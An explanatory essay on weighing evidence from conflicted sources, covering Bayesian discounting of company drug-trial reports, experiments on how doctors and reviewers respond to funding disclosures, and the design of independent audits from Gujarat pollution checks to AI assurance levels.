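Bias matters little when a trial is too small to reliably catch unsafe pills. The larger trial needs about 7,000 patients in each group to catch 90% of unsafe pills, assuming that 30 in every 1,000 patients on the placebo have serious side effects. The company's first trial had only 1,000 in each group, and an unsafe pill would pass a trial of that size about 77% of the time. With *f* at 0.77, a pass raises the doctor's confidence from 0.70 to 0.74 if the company is honest, and to 0.73 if *b* is 0.3. That difference is too small for the company's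 motives to be worth arguing about.

### Why bad news keeps its force

If the company reports that its pill failed the trial, the doctor doesn't need to discount the result for bias. An unsafe pill fails with probability 0.90 and a safe one with probability 0.05. The company publishes a failure only when it is reporting honestly, so the probability of a published failure is 0.90(1 − *b*) for an unsafe pill and 0.05(1 − *b*) for a safe one. The factor 1 − *b* cancels, so for any *b* below 1 an adverse report is 18 times as probable from an unsafe pill as from a safe one, and it lowers her confidence that the pill is safe from 0.70 to 0.11. This assumes that the company gains nothing from the bad news, which isn't true of every warning.

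Incompetence weakens a company's adverse reports as well as its "safe" ones, while self-interest alone weakens only the "safe" ones. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) models a source that is either fully reliable or reports at random, giving a positive report with probability *a*. The pill model is the extreme case in which *a* is 1, because an unreliable company always says "safe". If the company instead had a 0.3 chance of tossing a coin to decide what to report, the ratio for a "safe" report would be 3.7, and the ratio for an adverse report would fall from 18 to 4.2.

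### Reporting one pass out of five

A company can also mislead by choosing which honest results to publish. Suppose it runs five independent trials, each with the same *t* and *f*, and publishes one that passed. A safe pill is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe pill fails all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so it has a 41% chance of passing at least once. The likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to 2.4, and the doctor's confidence rises to 0.85 instead of 0.96. With 20 trials, the ratio would be 1.1.

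Knowing all five results could change her mind completely. If the pill passed once and failed four times, an unsafe pill would be about 11,000 times as likely as a safe one to produce that record.

This can happen without any single company hiding anything. Ioannidis gives the same formula for the case where several teams each run one study and readers hear only about a success. If five laboratories each tested the same product once and only the one with a good result published, the ratio would again be 2.4.

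Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows how a careful buyer would respond to such selection. His salesman has a fixed number of facts about a product, and the buyer has time to take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer can make this correction only if he knows how many facts there are. A doctor who has seen only the article therefore can't make the same correction unless she finds the five trials of the pill in a registry.

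### What silence means

Now suppose the doctor wants to know whether the pill is safe to take with a common painkiller. Her prior is again 0.70, and the company has published nothing on the question. Companies in its position run such a trial half the time, and they publish the result only if the pill passes.

If the combination is safe, the probability that she hears nothing is 0.5 (no trial) plus 0.5 × 0.05 (a trial that wrongly failed it), or 0.525. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95. Silence is nearly twice as probable if the combination is unsafe, so it lowers her confidence that the combination is safe from 0.70 to 0.56. The rule that a "safe" report never takes her below her prior doesn't apply here, because she has no report, and the reason may be that a trial failed the combination.

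The effect of silence depends on how likely it is that the company ran a trial:

| Chance that the company ran a trial | Doctor's confidence after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.11 |

If the company publishes a pass, the pass keeps its full ratio of 9.5, even though the company would have hidden a failure. With only one trial, the company has no second chance to get a good result. Withholding results makes the published ones less convincing only when the company has several results to choose from.

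The last row of the table, where silence is as damaging as a published failure, matches a famous result in economics. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So he does best by stating the exact number, and sellers disclose everything even without a law requiring it. Milgrom reached the same conclusion with a buyer whose attitude he calls "extreme skepticism".

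Their result needs several assumptions, and drug companies meet them only partly:

- **Sellers can't lie.** Grossman assumes that buyers can check every statement afterwards at no cost, and Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws.
- **Disclosure costs nothing.** Grossman admits that a doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. Patient records from a large trial raise the same difficulty.
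- **Buyers know what the seller knows about.** Milgrom says that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- **Buyers are suspicious enough.** A doctor who doesn't notice that a trial is missing will not mark the company down for it.

The third assumption fails most often. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality, because buyers might think the test didn't work. Some information therefore always stays hidden. Likewise, the company with the untested painkiller gets 0.56 for its silence instead of 0.11 because the doctor can't tell whether it ran the trial. A registry that lists trials before they begin removes that benefit.

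### Estimating *b* from drug trials

The Cochrane review found that industry-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies did. To turn this into a value for *b*, assume that 55% of independent studies are favourable. Then about 70% of sponsored ones are. If the whole difference comes from companies that would have reported a favourable result regardless:

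*0.70 = b + (1 − b) × 0.55*

This makes *b* about 0.33. A "safe" report then has a ratio of 2.4 and raises the doctor's confidence from 0.70 to 0.85.

The answer depends heavily on the 55%, which is only an assumption. If 40% of independent studies were favourable, *b* would be 0.18 and the doctor's confidence would be 0.90. If 70% were, *b* would be 0.63 and the doctor's confidence would be 0.77. The uncertainty in the 1.27 matters less. At 55%, its confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37 gives values of *b* from 0.21 to 0.45.

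This calculation also counts all of the excess as bias, although Oostrom found that companies pay for trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors. Suppose independent researchers running the companies' own trials would have got favourable results 62.5% of the time. About half the excess would then be genuine, and *b* would be only 0.2. On the other hand, the calculation treats academics' results as unbiased, but academics exaggerate too.

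Turner's comparison of journal articles with the FDA's verdicts avoids the problem of different drugs, because both cover the same antidepressant trials. Of the trials that the FDA judged positive, journals presented 97% as successes, compared with 31% of those it judged negative or questionable. An article reporting success therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 for the trial having really succeeded. The 31% corresponds to *b* and is close to 0.33. The match is partly luck, but two different methods at least give similar answers for published claims that a drug works.

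Neither method gives a usable number for safety claims. Cochrane's interval for harms is too wide. At 55%, its lower end would make *b* negative, implying that companies are more candid about harms than anyone else, and its upper end would mean that more than 100% of sponsored studies were favourable. The calculation is harder still for other industries. AI developers run different tests under different rules, and researchers have not compared hundreds of matched pairs of company and independent results. A reader could try 0.33 there as a starting guess, though nobody has measured the actual value.

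### Several reports from the same company

Suppose the company runs a second large trial and again reports "safe". It is tempting to multiply by 2.6 twice, which would take the doctor from 0.70 to 0.94. But if *b* describes the company, so that an unreliable company would say "safe" both times, the second report adds much less. The correct ratio for the pair is:

*[b + (1 − b)t²] / [b + (1 − b)f²]*

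With *b* at 0.3 this is 3.0, and her confidence goes from 0.86 after one report to 0.88 after two. A third favourable report lowers it very slightly. Even a safe pill fails one honest trial in 20, so a long run of perfect results is a little more likely to come from a company that always says "safe" than from an honest one. Bovens and Hartmann proved that such a drop can happen when one unreliable instrument keeps giving positive results on different tests of a hypothesis.

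If the second report comes from a reliable outsider, the ratios do multiply, and the doctor reaches 0.98. Bovens and Hartmann found that repeating a test with the same instrument is sometimes more useful than using a new one, because consistent answers suggest that the instrument's results aren't random. Consistent answers don't offer this reassurance when a source always says "safe" if unreliable, because such a source would be consistent anyway. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) similarly answer Ioannidis by showing that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. They also mention a survey of gene-disease associations in which only six of the 166 studied at least three times were consistently replicated.

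The doctor might learn from the company's reports how trustworthy it is. After one "safe" report, she should raise her estimate that the company always says "safe" from 0.30 to 0.38, because such a company is more likely to produce one. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines two models of readers who update their trust in this way, one by Bovens and Hartmann and one by Erik Olsson. Olsson's also allows for a source that consistently says the opposite of the truth.

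Merdes and colleagues warn that updating one report at a time gives evidence the wrong weight. In the pill example, a doctor who carried forward only her new figures of 0.86 for the pill and 0.38 for the company would reach 0.93 after the second report instead of the correct 0.88. Those two figures leave out the fact that the first report connected the two questions. If the pill is unsafe, the first report very probably came from a company that always says "safe", so a second report from it means little. To reach 0.88, she has to go back to her original figures and consider both reports together.

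Merdes and colleagues also simulated readers who each received ten reports from one source, with sources ranging from always wrong to always right. Readers who kept adjusting their trust were barely more accurate than one who kept it fixed at about two thirds. None of them caught a consistent liar they had trusted at the start. Telling the readers how often claims of that kind are true helped in some cases. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can solve the problem without a record of how a source's past claims turned out.

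### Whether people reason this way

Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, tested whether people follow this logic when they judge ad hominem arguments that condemn something because Hitler favoured it. In three experiments, people's judgments of the argument varied with the probabilities that ought to affect them. The researchers also applied Bayes' theorem to the participants' own stated probabilities, and report that the results supported the Bayesian account without adjusting the model to fit the data.

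This suggests that people treat facts about who supports a claim as evidence of a certain strength, which is how Bondy thinks they should treat a conflict of interest. It doesn't show that their probabilities are accurate, because someone can reason correctly from an exaggerated *b*. The experiments also didn't concern money, and Hitler's approval is an extreme case.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found some support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people judge the source itself. Participants at first trusted a source less when it reported that something unlikely was true. The pill model implies the same. If the doctor had begun with only a 0.20 chance that the pill was safe, the company's "safe" report should have raised her estimate of the chance that the company would call the pill safe whether or not it was from 0.30 to 0.61.

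### Choosing *b* without counting a fault twice

Two reasonable doctors can choose very different values of *b*. If both start at 0.70, one who sets *b* at 0.1 ends at 0.92 and one who sets it at 0.9 ends at 0.72. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows that the same evidence can polarise people who begin with different views of their sources' reliability. In the simple model, neither doctor becomes less confident that the pill is safe, but they agreed before reading the report and now differ by 20 percentage points.

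An older objection is that one number can't describe a witness. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* says that many thinkers of the late 19th century, including the logician John Venn, gave up on calculating the strength of testimony because the standard formula left out so much about each situation. The objection is fair against anyone who uses one value of *b* for everything a company publishes. It is weaker if the doctor chooses a separate value for each claim.

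She also doesn't need an exact value for *b*. She can work out the answer for the lowest and highest values she finds believable, say 0.2 and 0.45, which give 0.89 and 0.82. If she would make the same decision at both, she can stop. Otherwise she would do better to look for an independent result than to argue about whether *b* is 0.3 or 0.4.

Double counting is easier to avoid than uncertainty about *b*. Suppose the doctor notices that the trial stopped recording side effects too early, and she raises *f* from 0.10 to 0.30 because unsafe pills would now pass more often. Her confidence after a "safe" report is 0.88. If she also sets *b* to 0.33, from the Cochrane figures, it drops to 0.81. But early stopping may be one of the ways companies got their extra favourable results, so she may have marked the trial down twice for the same fault. Once she has allowed for a fault directly, *b* should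 cover only the possible company influence that she hasn't been able to check. If she thinks 0.1 is enough for that, her confidence is 0.86.

She can make the same mistake when choosing her prior. If she chose 0.70 partly because of a newspaper story based on the company's report, using the report again would count the good news twice. If she had already lowered her prior because "drug companies always say their pills are safe", she would be penalising the company before it had said anything about this pill.

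## How readers over-correct and under-correct

Most readers see who paid for a study and trust it either a bit less or as much as before. Few use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to discount it. Researchers have run experiments to find out whether readers lower their trust, and whether they do so by a sensible amount.

### Doctors and invented drugs

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 (53%) took part. Each doctor read abstracts of three trials of invented drugs, which The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* lists as "lampytinib" for high cholesterol, "bondaglutaraz" for diabetes and "provasinab" for angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was (low, medium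 or high) and what the abstract said about funding. The abstract either mentioned no funder or named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

High methodological rigour roughly tripled the odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug, compared with medium rigour (an odds ratio of 3.07), while low rigour cut the odds by 36%. Industry funding lowered the odds by 32% compared with no funding statement, and by 48% compared with NIH funding. If half the doctors would have prescribed a drug after reading an abstract with no funding statement, about 40% would have done so after reading that a company had funded the trial. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors had marked down industry trials "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies".

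This worried the researchers. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) quotes their view that rigour, not funding, "should be a primary determinant" of a trial's credibility, and Drazen agreed in an editorial. But the doctors did give rigour more weight overall. Industry funding reduced a trial's credibility about as much as a drop from medium to low rigour, and much less than a drop from high to medium. If the two effects multiply, a highly rigorous company trial would still have persuaded more doctors than a moderately rigorous NIH one.

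*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, defends the doctors' skepticism about company-funded trials. It points out that neither an abstract nor an eight-page article can describe every decision in a trial. A company can tilt many of those decisions in its favour, and the trial will still look large, randomised and blinded. This argument is stronger for doctors who have only an abstract than for readers who have checked the protocol and data.

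It is harder to say whether readers should lower their trust in strong and weak trials by the same amount. Good methods leave a company less room to influence the result, but in the pill calculation, the same chance that a trial would report "safe" whether or not the pill is safe weakens the evidence from a strong trial more than from a weak one. The experiment can't settle this because its drugs were fictional, so there was no correct level of confidence in them.

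The study may also exaggerate how much doctors discount industry-funded research in practice. The blog post notes that the participants knew the study was about funding disclosures, and doctors know they are supposed to be suspicious of drug companies.

### Real abstracts

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tried to make their study more like ordinary reading. They took 75 real abstracts of company-funded drug trials that had reached favourable conclusions, and disguised the drugs and authors. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract, without knowing that the researchers were comparing different versions. One version didn't mention funding, another named the company that funded the trial, and a third also listed the authors' ties to that company.

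The doctors' average confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.6 with no funding statement, 3.8 with the company named, and 3.2 with both the company and the authors' ties disclosed. None of the differences was statistically significant. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues planned the trial to detect only a large effect, about 1.3 points, and say they can't rule out a smaller one.

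This result is compatible with the American one. Kesselheim and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.71 for doctors' confidence in company trials compared with trials with no funding statement. That converts very roughly to half a point on the French scale. French doctors who read about both the company and the authors' ties were 0.4 points less confident than those who read about neither, with an interval from 1.3 points less to 0.4 points more. The French doctors may also have assumed a company had paid whether or not the abstract mentioned it, since companies fund most drug trials.

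Other experiments disagree about whether disclosing a financial interest lowers trust. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes one in which *BMJ* readers found an article on shingles less believable if its authors said they worked for a drug company. In the paper's own experiment, hospital clinicians gave credibility scores about 31% lower when conflicts were disclosed. But *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference, although the psychiatrists were more critical of an abstract if it reported a positive result.

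### Peer reviewers

Peer reviewers read the whole manuscript and are supposed to catch bias before publication. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' conflict of interest statements and the others did not.

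The conflict-of-interest statements had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the statement gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.85 from those who didn't. The interval for the difference runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.26 points higher among reviewers who saw the statement. The journal's editors had said a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper, so the trial rules out a drop of that size.

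In a follow-up survey, reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for the ones they knew about. Yet 81% of those asked said that the statement had not affected their written comments. Many of the declared conflicts gave them little to correct for, so this answer doesn't show that they were fooling themselves. The journal's form asked about grants of any kind, and of the 525 manuscripts with something to declare, 140 reported government money and only 115 reported commercial money. Reviewers on average disagreed that these manuscripts' authors had significant conflicts. For the commercially funded manuscripts alone, the scores were again nearly identical, though John and colleagues say the group was too small for a reliable test.

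The reviewers were also judging whether a paper was good enough to publish, which is a different question from whether its conclusion is true. In a 2020 interview with the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet, Løberg suggested that knowing about a conflict might affect a study's credibility rather than its perceived quality. A reviewer could give the blood pressure trial's methods the highest rating and still wonder whether the company had run another trial.

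Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, are more optimistic about peer reviewers. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and their disclosure statement says that several of the paper's recommendations could expand Irregular's market. They gave the statement to their peer reviewers because, they write, research shows that telling reviewers about conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions". They name no study there, and the trial by John and colleagues found no such effect. The experiments with abstracts don't support the claim either, because at most they show that some readers lower their ratings, not that they find more faults.

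Gekker and colleagues' procedure is better than their justification for it. They asked reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome whether the methods could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. John and colleagues suspect that disclosure had so little effect at their journal partly because nobody tells reviewers how to respond. A reviewer who learns of a serious conflict might reject the paper, look harder at its methods or consult another expert, and there is no agreement on which is right. Specific questions might help reviewers decide, though the trial didn't test them.

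### Jars of coins

To find out whether people discount by the right amount, researchers need a question with a known answer. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins and randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or guessers. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. The advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser.

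Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and the guesser either did or didn't see a note saying so. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation with the same title as the article, gives the averages for the six jars, which were really worth $18.16 on average:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
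| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. The guessers trusted the advice less, but not by enough to make up for this. Suggestions rose by $4.00 when the conflict was disclosed, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The guessers' errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell, though the drop in earnings just missed the usual threshold for significance.

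Cain and his colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to cancel out the discount they expected, or may have felt free to mislead people who "had been warned".

The table shows one weakness of the experiment. With the conflict disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right. Students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth by accident, and a guesser who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, in which the guessers estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. This time the guessers discounted the advice significantly, which helped them, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011)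 reports that they still earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in the dissertation, students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling them that the person who suggested it wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference.

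### When disclosure works better

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three later experiments with more favorable results for disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers had reputations to protect and listeners learned how earlier advice had turned out. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could punish bad advisers, and Sah found less when advisers were reminded of a professional duty to put clients first.

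Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying too easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside it was obviously false. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but readers can check the objection against the experiments. Church and Kuang also concede that their punishments were unrealistically certain. Priya's close calls are more like the coin jars, since nobody could prove that she had misclassified four side effects on purpose.

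That doesn't mean a funding statement should make a reader discount an article further. Researchers who compare company trials with others usually learn who paid from the articles themselves, so the difference they measure already includes any extra exaggeration that disclosure causes. The students were also playing for a few dollars, with no regulator checking their work.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can pressure people to follow advice given in person. In a dice experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, 52% of people followed bad advice when the adviser's conflict was hidden, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it. The effect weakened when people could choose in private or after a delay, so it matters more for a patient sitting opposite her doctor than for someone reading an article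 at home.

Laws that make payments public have had mixed effects. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic ones. A US federal law hardly changed companies' average payments to prescribers, but it led them to pay more to fewer doctors.

### Checking one's own discount

A reader can take three precautions against discounting claims by intuition. John and colleagues warn that researchers should test rules for interpreting disclosures before journals adopt them, so these precautions are sensible but unproven.

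The doctor can judge the methods before she looks at the funder. A colleague could cover the company's name and the funding statement before she writes down what she thinks of the dose, the length of the trial and the side-effect counts. After uncovering the name, she should go back to the decisions the company could have influenced. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* similarly describes conflict of interest statements as context for judging things like the comparator and selective reporting. If she now thinks less of the randomisation, she should be able to say what she missed the first time.

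She can also write the discount down. Suppose she was 90% confident that the pill was safe before she saw who paid, and 80% confident afterwards. She notes her reasons next to those figures, say 5 points for Priya's close calls and 5 for trials that the company may not have published. If a registry then shows that there were no other trials, she can add the second 5 points back. Writing down both figures would also show her if she had made the mistake that John's reviewers may have made, of believing they had allowed for a conflict when their score hadn't changed.

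Finally, she can ask whether she would apply the same discount to a study whose result she didn't want. Suppose she has prescribed the pill for years and wants it to be safe. She takes 10 points off the company's favourable trial, then reads a study that finds the pill dangerous and was funded by lawyers suing the company. If the lawyers had as much opportunity to influence their study as the company had with its trial, she should discount it about as heavily. A doctor who dislikes drug companies can run the same test in reverse. In both cases the funder must have wanted the result, so a company-funded trial that finds the company's own pill dangerous would be a poor comparison.

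This test also applies to the reader's own income. The Dutch psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. The money may have influenced them, or doctors who already trusted companies may have been more willing to accept it.

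## Choosing and paying an independent checker

Readers often adjust badly for a company's financial interest, so the doctor would be better off if someone outside the company checked its trial of the blood pressure pill. But the check helps only if the checker doesn't stand to gain from the same result as the company. Suppose the company hires a laboratory to recount the serious side effects, and the laboratory gets half its income from the company. If the laboratory counts 40 where the company counted 31, it may lose that income. So when it agrees with the company, the doctor learns only slightly more than she would from a second company report.

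An audit is independent if the auditor neither gains from a favourable result nor depends on the audited company for work. A laboratory that owns no shares in the company can still depend on it for work, in which case its audit is not independent.

### Five kinds of control

A company can influence its checker in at least five ways, and removing one leaves the others in place:

- **Selection.** A company that chooses its own checker can avoid the strict ones, which then lose business to lenient ones.
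- **Payment.** A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but the checker may still hope for more work next year.
- **Scope.** The company could ask the laboratory to recount the 31 and 29 side effects without looking for other trials.
- **Access.** A checker who sees only summaries of the patient files can't find a heart attack that somebody recorded as flu.
- **Publication.** If the company can block a report, the public will mostly see favourable ones.

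Kalkar and colleagues think that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, largely control all five. Control over scope is the easiest to miss. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled while the company runs a riskier model internally. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their questions and methods before testing, much as researchers preregister drug trials, so that later changes of scope are visible.

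A short standard form published with each audit, sometimes called an audit card, could show who controlled what. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar public statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. They would also let evaluators conclude that there was too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

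The best test of whether it matters who chooses and pays the checker comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably never took all the measurements, even though the regulator could strike them off for filing false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

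Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, moved a random half to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
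2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

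Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

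The study's averages also show that an inspector could learn little from a clean report under the old system. About 56 of every 100 readings were truly within the limits, but auditors reported that 85 were, so a clean reading was right at most 66% of the time. Without any audit, an inspector could have assumed a 56% chance that a plant complied, which is hardly worse. Under the new system, about 62 of every 100 readings were within the limits and auditors reported 67, so a clean reading could be right up to 92% of the time.

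Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than under the old one. The reform therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A case study from the researchers' own network, J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, reports a 28% fall in emissions. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

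The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up most, but many stayed above the limits. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their utilities, but it rarely did so for small breaches.

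### What the experiment leaves open

The reform introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

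Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faced no back-checks could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would keep getting hired, and occasional back-checks would do little to change that. A reform that copies only one part therefore may not reproduce the 80% result.

The reform also didn't solve selective reporting. In each year of the experiment, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit, and the new system didn't significantly change that share. Duflo and colleagues add that the benefits could shrink over time if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

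The regulator acted on the results. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator approved random allocation, fixed fees and academic rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so regulators can't choose them either.

Two chemists with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent AI evaluators can disagree in good faith about what a model can do, because the answer depends on how hard and how cleverly they test it. Paying them for accuracy would be difficult without an agreed right answer. Random assignment and central payment don't have this problem, although an AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need that kind of time to learn about a company.

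### How much an AI audit can establish

Even an auditor with no stake in the result can only vouch for what it has examined. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
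| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in whatever they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Verify continuously, with surprise inspections and checks on computer hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

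Level 1 is a bit like a cardiologist testing the pill for a few weeks but taking the company's word for how it ran its trials. Level 2 is more like recounting side effects from a sample of the patient files, which can expose a company that published only its best test results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought only level 1 was already achievable and levels 3 and 4 would have to wait until at least 2027.

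They would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit only at level 3 and above. For lower levels, they rely on safeguards such as disclosing financial ties and making people wait before moving between auditors and developers, though they want progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but someone trying to sell audits would not have written the third column of the table.

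### Why developers invite outsiders in

Developers have their own reasons to want outside testing. A specialist may find a dangerous flaw before customers do, and buyers give more weight to a favourable report from a respected outsider than to the company's own. Outside testing also lets a company prove a claim without publishing its secrets. For example, METR read an unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and could then tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

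OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic has since set up an evaluation practice with the consulting company Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues, who describe these plans, think the plans leave evaluators relying on the companies' goodwill. They also report that disagreements about publishing findings have already begun.

An evaluator given inside access can see far more than one who buys access like any other customer, and can probably catch more honest mistakes. But the company still decides who gets inside access. If it can also delay or edit the findings, the extra access will benefit the company more than the public.

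### Licensed verifiers and the referee problem

One popular proposal is for governments to license private organisations, which supporters call independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the idea, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed under the name "regulatory markets". The state decides the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed verifiers compete to certify that developers achieve them. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

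AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Competition might then reward the verifier that developers find easiest to satisfy. A government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had that power over auditors, and clean reports there were still often false. Revoking licences works only if someone repeats enough of the checks to identify the lenient verifiers.

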